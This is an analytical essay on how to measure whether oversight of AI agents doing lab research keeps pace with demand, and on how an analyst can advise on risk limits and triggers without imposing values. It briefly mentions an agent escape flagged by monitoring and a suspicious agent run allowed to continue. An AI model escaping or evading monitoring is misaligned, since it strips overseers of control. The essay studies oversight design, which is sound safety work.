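As before, *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the loss, *k* the effectiveness of oversight and *c* its cost. If *p* doubles, demand rises by ln(2)/*k* whatever the actor's *L* or *c*, because ln(2*kpL*/*c*) = ln(2) + ln(*kpL*/*c*). With *k* = 3, the rise is 0.23.

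Consider the two earlier actors that agreed on every fact but counted losses of 100 and 300. Suppose the lab achieves 0.5, halfway between no oversight and the most that is practical:

| Loss counted | Demand before | Demand after | Change | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.60 | +0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.96 | +0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

Both actors think demand has risen by 0.23, so an analyst could report the rise without taking a side. But they still disagree about how well the lab is doing. The actor that counts a loss of 100 used to think the lab had more oversight than it needed and now sees a small shortfall. The other saw a shortfall from the start and now thinks it has doubled.

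Any change that multiplies *pL*/*c* by the same factor for everyone, not only a change in *p*, shifts everyone's demand for oversight by the same amount, provided they agree on *k* and none of them is already at zero or full oversight. If they disagree on *k*, they still agree on the direction of the change but not its size. When *p* doubles, someone who thinks oversight is half as effective (*k* = 1.5) wants 0.46 more oversight, while someone who thinks it is twice as effective (*k* = 6) wants only 0.12 more.

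### When they don't

Better oversight can raise one actor's demand for it and lower another's. Suppose a new monitor raises *k* from 3 to 4. An actor with *pL*/*c* = 3 reduces its demand from 0.73 to 0.62 because it now gets more safety from less oversight. An actor with *pL*/*c* = 2/3 increases its demand slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25, because oversight that was barely worth its cost now provides more safety for the same cost. The dividing line is at *pL*/*c* ≈ 0.79. Labs frequently improve their monitors, so this situation isn't rare.

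Measuring demand by the risk that each actor would leave in place partly solves this problem. At its preferred level of oversight, an actor leaves a share *c*/(*kpL*) of the original risk. When *k* rises from 3 to 4, this share falls from 11% to 8% for the actor with high demand and from 50% to 37.5% for the actor with low demand. Both therefore want a safer research process, although the first would use less oversight than before and the second would use more. But a lab can count its reviews and alerts much more easily than it can measure the remaining risk.

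The gap can also widen when oversight becomes cheaper, even if the lab's research is no more dangerous than before. Chan and colleagues treat better and cheaper tools as additional capacity, which can narrow the gap. But if the tools halve *c*, both actors in the table want 0.23 more oversight, because more of it is now worth its cost. If the lab then doesn't use the tools, the gap widens.

Actors at a limit respond differently from others. An actor that counts a loss of 1,000 already wants full oversight, so doubling *p* can't raise its demand. One that counts a loss of 10 wants no oversight before or after the doubling. If the loss is 20, demand rises from zero to only 0.06. None of these actors' demand falls, but it would be wrong to report that everyone's had risen. The actor already at full oversight may also think that the work has become too dangerous to continue, which the model doesn't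 allow for.

When several changes push demand in opposite directions, the overall result can depend on whose losses count. Feedbagel quotes Anthropic as saying that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with Claude's capabilities and access. Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* falls from 2% to 1%, while the damage to the lab rises from 100 to 150 and the damage to everyone else rises from 200 to 800. A lab that counts only its own losses reduces its demand from 0.37 to 0.27, while a government that counts all the damage increases its demand from 0.73 to 0.89. Even though both accept the same figures, an analyst can't say whether demand has gone up or down without deciding how much other people's losses matter.

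### The argument, premise by premise

Chan and colleagues explain their focus on changes only in a brief footnote, but the reasoning behind it seems to be this:

1. People want different amounts of oversight because they make different trade-offs.
2. They can still agree on whether a development raises or lowers the amount needed.
3. An analyst can observe these developments and how much oversight a lab carries out.
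4. An analyst can therefore say whether the oversight gap is growing without choosing a trade-off.

People also disagree about facts, such as how often agents would cause harm. Nobody can settle these disagreements soon, and labs have to make decisions in the meantime. The disagreements can also affect how people interpret a change. When OpenAI's monitoring quickly flagged an escape in September, one observer could have concluded that agents were more dangerous than expected, and another that monitoring worked better than expected. In the model, the first observer would raise *p* and the second would raise *k*, so they may disagree about whether demand has gone up.

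The cases above show that people can't always agree on the direction of change. The best reply is to claim less, by reporting each development separately and concluding that demand has risen only if the important changes all point the same way. Chan and colleagues come close to this, since they propose no overall index and recommend reading the metrics together. They would be especially concerned, for example, if AI systems took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in their work also increased. But an analyst who follows this rule will often have to say that the direction is unclear. At Anthropic, failures are becoming less likely and potentially more damaging, so the analyst couldn't say whether demand has risen at one of the labs where an answer would be most useful.

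The changes are also hard to observe from outside. Labs would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. Even at METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, team members disagreed about how to interpret the data. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

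Studying changes helps, because a consistent error distorts a trend much less than a level. If a lab always misses 30% of its defects, a rise from 100 to 150 appears in its records as a rise from 70 to 105, which is still 50%. This works only if the method stays the same. Anthropic's index of research automation, which it plans to publish regularly, shows the share of work that Claude leads rising from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If a new model judged the same work differently, the index could change even if the work had not. Anthropic could check for this by having both the old and new models rate the same sample. It also plans to have outside evaluators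 monitor such metrics.

Even an analyst who can observe both demand and oversight achieved can't tell whether the gap between them has widened unless the two are in comparable units. In the model, if demand rises by 0.23 and oversight achieved rises by 0.10, the gap widens by 0.13. At a real lab, the analyst might know that agents have gained new permissions and that staff spend more hours on review, but there is no way to convert permissions into hours. Defects that get past review are probably the best available guide, because they reflect the quality of both the work and the checking, but they don't capture rare, severe failures that haven't happened yet.

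### What a decision-maker can learn

With good data, a decision-maker can use the method to see whether the need for oversight is rising or falling, and sometimes whether oversight is keeping up. A company could then decide where to look more closely, and a government could decide what to ask labs to report. The results may come late, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. A small change in a metric can also mean large consequences if agents take over the last step that had been holding research back.

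A wider gap isn't enough to justify more oversight. If *p* had risen by a fifth instead of doubling, the actor that counts a loss of 100 would have wanted 0.43, still less than the 0.5 the lab was achieving. Bodkin and colleagues make a related criticism, asking what value of such metrics would indicate excessive risk. Chan and colleagues don't set any thresholds for action, and in their summary of the paper they leave to future work the question of how to respond.

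The method can also miss a long-standing shortfall. After incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. If neither the tests nor the defences had changed for a year, a study of changes over that year would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had to decide that one layer was not enough before it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and began adding more layers, including monitoring that could intervene in real time.

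## What other ways are there to stay neutral, and when must someone choose?

Tracking changes in the demand for oversight doesn't tell a lab or a government which oversight to adopt. An analyst can help with that choice without making it by listing the options that no other option beats, finding the cheapest way to meet a limit someone else has set, looking for the choice with the smallest possible regret, or giving conditional advice. Each method leaves the main value judgement to someone else, but the analyst still makes smaller ones.

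### Listing the options that nothing beats

The analyst scores every option on each thing that matters, such as risk, delay and cost, without adding the scores together. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The analyst removes the beaten options and lets the reader pick from the rest.

Here is an example with four oversight regimes and invented figures for one year:

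| Regime | Chance of serious harm | Delay to research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 3% | 1 week | $20 million |
| Targeted review (monitors, and people review the riskiest work) | 1.5% | 3 weeks | $50 million |
| Universal review (people review everything, without monitors) | 2% | 8 weeks | $90 million |
| Isolation (targeted review in isolated research environments) | 0.8% | 10 weeks | $120 million |

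Targeted review has lower risk, delay and cost than universal review, so nobody who cares only about those three things has a reason to choose universal review. The other three regimes remain options. Moving from monitoring only to targeted review lowers risk by 1.5 percentage points but adds two weeks and $30 million. Moving from targeted review to isolation lowers risk by another 0.7 points but adds seven more weeks and $70 million. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on the reader's values.

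The result is an incomplete ranking, which places targeted review above universal review but doesn't order the three remaining regimes. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people can still choose sensibly from such a ranking. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative beats. He gives the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better, although either would have saved it. A lab can likewise adopt a maximal regime without proving that it is the best. But the lab's choice matters more than the choice between haystacks, because the three regimes expose other people to very different amounts of risk.

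Partial agreement can narrow the options. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that people who roughly agree on how to weigh different individuals' welfare can rank more options than people who agree on nothing. Similarly, if everyone accepts that removing a percentage point of risk is worth at least $50 million and that a week's delay costs at most $10 million, then targeted review brings at least $75 million of extra safety for at most $50 million. That rules out the monitoring-only option, even if nobody agrees on the exact values.

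The analyst uses judgement mostly in choosing what to score. If the table included how well staff understand the research, universal review might score best on that criterion and return to the list. Each extra criterion makes it harder for one option to beat another on every criterion. If scores were random and unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 8 with three criteria and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. An analyst could protect a favourite by adding a criterion on which it does well. The scores are also only estimates, and if the risk under universal review could plausibly be as low as 1.2%, it is too early to remove that option.

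### Meeting a limit that someone else has set

If someone with authority has decided how much risk is acceptable, the analyst can estimate the risk of each option, remove those above the limit and find the cheapest of the rest. With a limit of 1.6% a year, the lab in the example should choose targeted review. With a limit of 1.4%, only isolation qualifies, which costs $70 million more and takes seven weeks longer. The analyst can point out this jump in cost and delay without saying which limit is right.

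Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

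AI companies did not seem to have clear limits of this kind in 2024. They mostly used capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes these thresholds as the usual way of deciding whether risk is acceptable, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 16% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but had not stated the maximum risk it would accept.

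Capability is easier to test than risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two. A company or regulator would set a risk limit, model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the capability level at which the risk would pass the limit as the working threshold. The researchers want the risk limit to inform decisions rather than settle them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

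Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The analyst may then have to decide what the limit covers. American launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. This barely changed the total, but if they had kept the separate limits and later split the same dangers into ten categories, the total allowed would have risen to 300 in a million.

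The period matters just as much. In the paper on risk ceilings and deadlines, Gan uses a ceiling of 4.92% a month for three labs together, or about 1.6% each. Risk that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30)). The plans Gan examines leave much less total risk because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Why a risk ceiling and a deadline can conflict

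An authority can also set two limits that no plan can meet at the same time. Gan's regulator could face this problem because, before anyone knows how productive safety research is, it has to promise both the risk ceiling and a delay of at most a year.

Safety research has to halve the final model's risk about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by fitting it to judgements by the AI Futures Project. At that productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if safety research gets all the compute, so compliance takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research is half as productive, the minimum doubles to 34.4 months. Only 30 months are available, so the regulator has to break one of its promises.

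A ceiling on risk fixes the risk but lets the delay vary. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down to stay under the ceiling falls 25 months behind if productivity is half the fitted value, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter. If the lab instead fixes each activity's share of compute, the milestones arrive on known dates, but the risk depends on how well safety research works.

The 17.2 months are also a minimum, because a lab that gives all its compute to safety research can't develop anything else. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research, then following the original development path a year late. The lab's compute quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, which leaves the rest for safety research. The lab can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. Below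 57%, it can't keep both under any plan. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether it can.

Keeping both promises this way leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator that set limits only on risk and delay might not have intended that. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, another plan also meets both limits and reduces customers' loss to 4.1%, but it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 2%. Gan reports risk and lost services side by side without converting one into the other. Neither plan is better on both measures, so the regulator still has to choose between them after setting the two limits.

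### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

When nobody can say how likely the different situations are, an analyst can compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the situation that occurs. The analyst finds each option's largest regret across all the situations considered, then recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest.

To apply this to the three surviving regimes, the analyst needs a common unit. Let serious harm cost $10 billion and a week's delay $10 million. Targeted review then costs $80 million in money and delay, plus $150 million in expected harm, for a total of $230 million. The danger from agents might also be three times as high as estimated, or a tenth as high. The regrets, in millions of dollars, are:

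| Regime | Danger as estimated | Three times as high | A tenth as high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 100 | 470 | 0 | 470 |
| Targeted review | 0 | 70 | 35 | 70 |
| Isolation | 70 | 0 | 168 | 168 |

The analyst chooses targeted review without having to give any of the three situations a probability. But the answer can depend on which situations the analyst includes. If the analyst adds one in which the danger is ten times as high as estimated, the largest regret for targeted review rises to 560, while for isolation it stays at 168, so the analyst now chooses isolation.

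Gan uses this method in the paper on dividing a lab's compute, where a regulator has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible technologies, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growing compute, whether it also advances capability, and whether the danger continues after the final model arrives. In all 13, the regulator has to keep customers' losses within a set limit and delay within 12 months.

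If the service budget is 11.5% and customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees, the regulator gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety research and 35.5% to customers. The regulator's largest regret is then 5.90 percentage points of catastrophe risk. In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regret rounds to zero.

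Nearly all the regret comes from safety work that also advances capability, because this changes which divisions of compute are feasible. Extra safety compute then also speeds up development, so customers get better models sooner and lose less service overall. A regulator that knew this could give more compute to safety research, but one that doesn't know has to choose shares that would still be feasible if safety work had no such side benefit. When it has none, customers lose the same amount of service under a given division of compute, and the same dates are met, however productive safety research is, and much the same division is best.

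In Gan's exercise, knowing whether safety work advances capability would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The productivity of safety research has a large effect on how much risk remains but makes little difference to which affordable division is best.

Regret can be small even when the risk is enormous. In the technology where danger continues at full strength after the final model arrives, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe but zero regret, because no other affordable shares that Gan tested do better. A regulator that looked only at regret might allow a project it should stop.

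The choice of scale for regret is also a judgement. Gan uses percentage points of probability, which makes differences look small when catastrophe is almost certain. Reducing the risk from 99% to 98% and from 50% to 49% are both one-point changes, but the first removes about 35 times as much cumulative hazard. Gan notes that the rules could rank differently in the most dangerous cases if regret were measured in cumulative hazard.

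### Giving conditional advice

An analyst can also calculate where the best option changes and make a conditional recommendation, leaving the reader to supply the cost of the harm. In the example, assuming a week's delay costs $10 million, the lab should choose monitoring if serious harm would cost less than about $3.3 billion, targeted review if it would cost between that and $20 billion, and isolation if it would cost more. Each threshold is the extra cost of a step divided by the risk it removes ($50 million / 0.015 and $140 million / 0.007).

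Gan advises regulators that they can promise both the ceiling and the deadline if they can rule out the productivity of safety research being below 69% of its fitted value. The more low values they can rule out, the less service customers must lose.

This is probably the most useful of the four methods for a report with many readers, but it works only if they can tell which condition applies to them. A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is can't tell whether Gan's condition holds. Three possible costs of harm, three costs of delay and three levels of monitor performance already make 27 cases, and an analyst who prints only four has judged which readers matter. The phrase "if you accept this risk" can also mislead, because the person who accepts a risk may not be the one who would be harmed.

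### Can an analyst leave every value judgement to others?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that full neutrality is impossible. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

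Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting it themselves. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake could be trivial in one and disastrous in another, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. For example, an analyst could report a 10% chance that an agent has tampered with an experiment. One lab might carry on because it can easily repeat the experiment, while another might stop because it is about to base a large training run on the result.

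Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that being 10% confident of something is not the same as accepting a statement about one's confidence. This seems right, but it does little to explain how the analyst arrived at the figure.

Heather Douglas took up that point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes a missed danger more likely. Scientists make choices like this long before they calculate a probability.

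Oversight data contain many ambiguous cases. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts of agents at work and find 10 clear cases of misconduct and 40 that could be either misconduct or honest error. The misconduct rate is between 1% and 5%, depending on how they classify the 40 ambiguous cases. The analyst can follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting the whole range and the classification rule that produces each end. This helps a lot when the result depends mainly on one choice, but an analysis may involve hundreds of small choices, too many for any reader to review.

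In later work, Douglas accepted using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but rejected treating values as evidence. For example, an analyst who fears a catastrophe may reasonably ask for stronger proof that a monitor works, but that fear does not justify reporting a lower detection rate than the tests found.

### A gate needs a number

Jeffrey's reply works much better for a report than for a gate. A gate must either stop a job or let it continue, so someone has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

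Let *p* be the probability that a job is harmful, *M* the loss from letting a harmful job continue, and *F* the loss from stopping a harmless one. Stopping is the better choice when the expected loss from continuing is larger:

p·M > (1 − p)·F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the gate should stop any job with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The engineer who sets the threshold is judging how bad the harm would be, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

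A rule that assigns the burden of proof can serve the same purpose without a number. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for high-priority alerts, for example, doubt leads to a pause. When on-call staff let a suspicious cybersecurity run continue in June 2026, they seem to have resolved doubt in favor of continuing. Identical evidence would lead to different outcomes under these two approaches.

For research as a whole, there is mostly no set point at which someone must choose. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research is done by agents and how often people intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither company has proposed a value that would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues also propose comprehension audits, which would stop work when its authors can't explain it. Auditors would still have to judge what counts as an adequate explanation.

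Some companies do have triggers for the speed of AI progress. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording in three safety frameworks:

- Anthropic's threshold is double the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.
- OpenAI's is a model improvement that would have taken a full generation in 2024, achieved in a fifth of the time and sustained for several months.
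- Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model, with no figure.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They treat this as equivalent to Anthropic's threshold of double the pace for a year, because both add 12 months of extra progress (for the fivefold pace, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12).

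They then test whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview model crossed the threshold. Over 134 days, the score of Anthropic's best model on a combined index of benchmarks rose from 145 to 161. That is about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. The increase is well short of fivefold, but it is more than double, so it would meet Anthropic's threshold if the pace lasted a year and automation was a substantial cause. A regulator can't decide from this measurement alone whether to intervene at two or at five.

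The proposed minimum is neutral between the three companies, because it uses the least demanding trigger that all of them have implicitly accepted, but not between the companies and people who want an earlier stop. It also measures progress only after the lab has made it. It doesn't measure oversight, so a lab could stay below five times the trend while its staff gradually lost track of what its agents were doing.

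A precise trigger may also miss the danger it is meant to catch. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for automated research. One thought that the more concrete such a line became, the less it had to do with the actual danger. These doubts are a good reason to revise triggers and use several at once, but a weaker reason to have none, because without triggers work continues by default until someone objects.

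### Who may set the trigger?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they start a large training run or release a model, but most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in it. A regulator can consult them before deciding, as the American nuclear regulator has done.

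Regulators can have legitimacy and still lack the necessary knowledge. Labs know what their models can do and how staff use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. External assessors may have the expertise to judge the evidence, but nobody elected them, and some depend on the labs for access. It therefore makes sense to divide the work, so that a public authority would set the acceptable risk, assessors would estimate how much risk a lab is running, and the lab would find the cheapest way to stay within the limit. Gan describes a similar proposal from the AI Futures Project, in which a government sets a monthly cap and outside assessors judge each company's risk.

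No public authority has yet set such a limit for research inside the labs, where AI agents are already at work. Until one does, each lab's leaders have to choose a provisional limit themselves. Gan notes that the White House Accord makes a committee of each company's board responsible for overseeing the results of outside audits. That committee may be better placed to choose the limit than the team whose project would stop. It could publish the limit and its reasons before the results come in, so that outsiders can see if the lab later changes it.

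Koessler and colleagues suggest that, instead of stopping work at once, a lab that crosses a trigger could be required to run deeper tests or to tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the next step. By Rudner's reasoning, a less burdensome response needs less evidence to justify it. A lab could therefore set a low trigger for notifying its board and a higher one for halting a training run, and people who disagree about when to halt might still agree on when the board should know.
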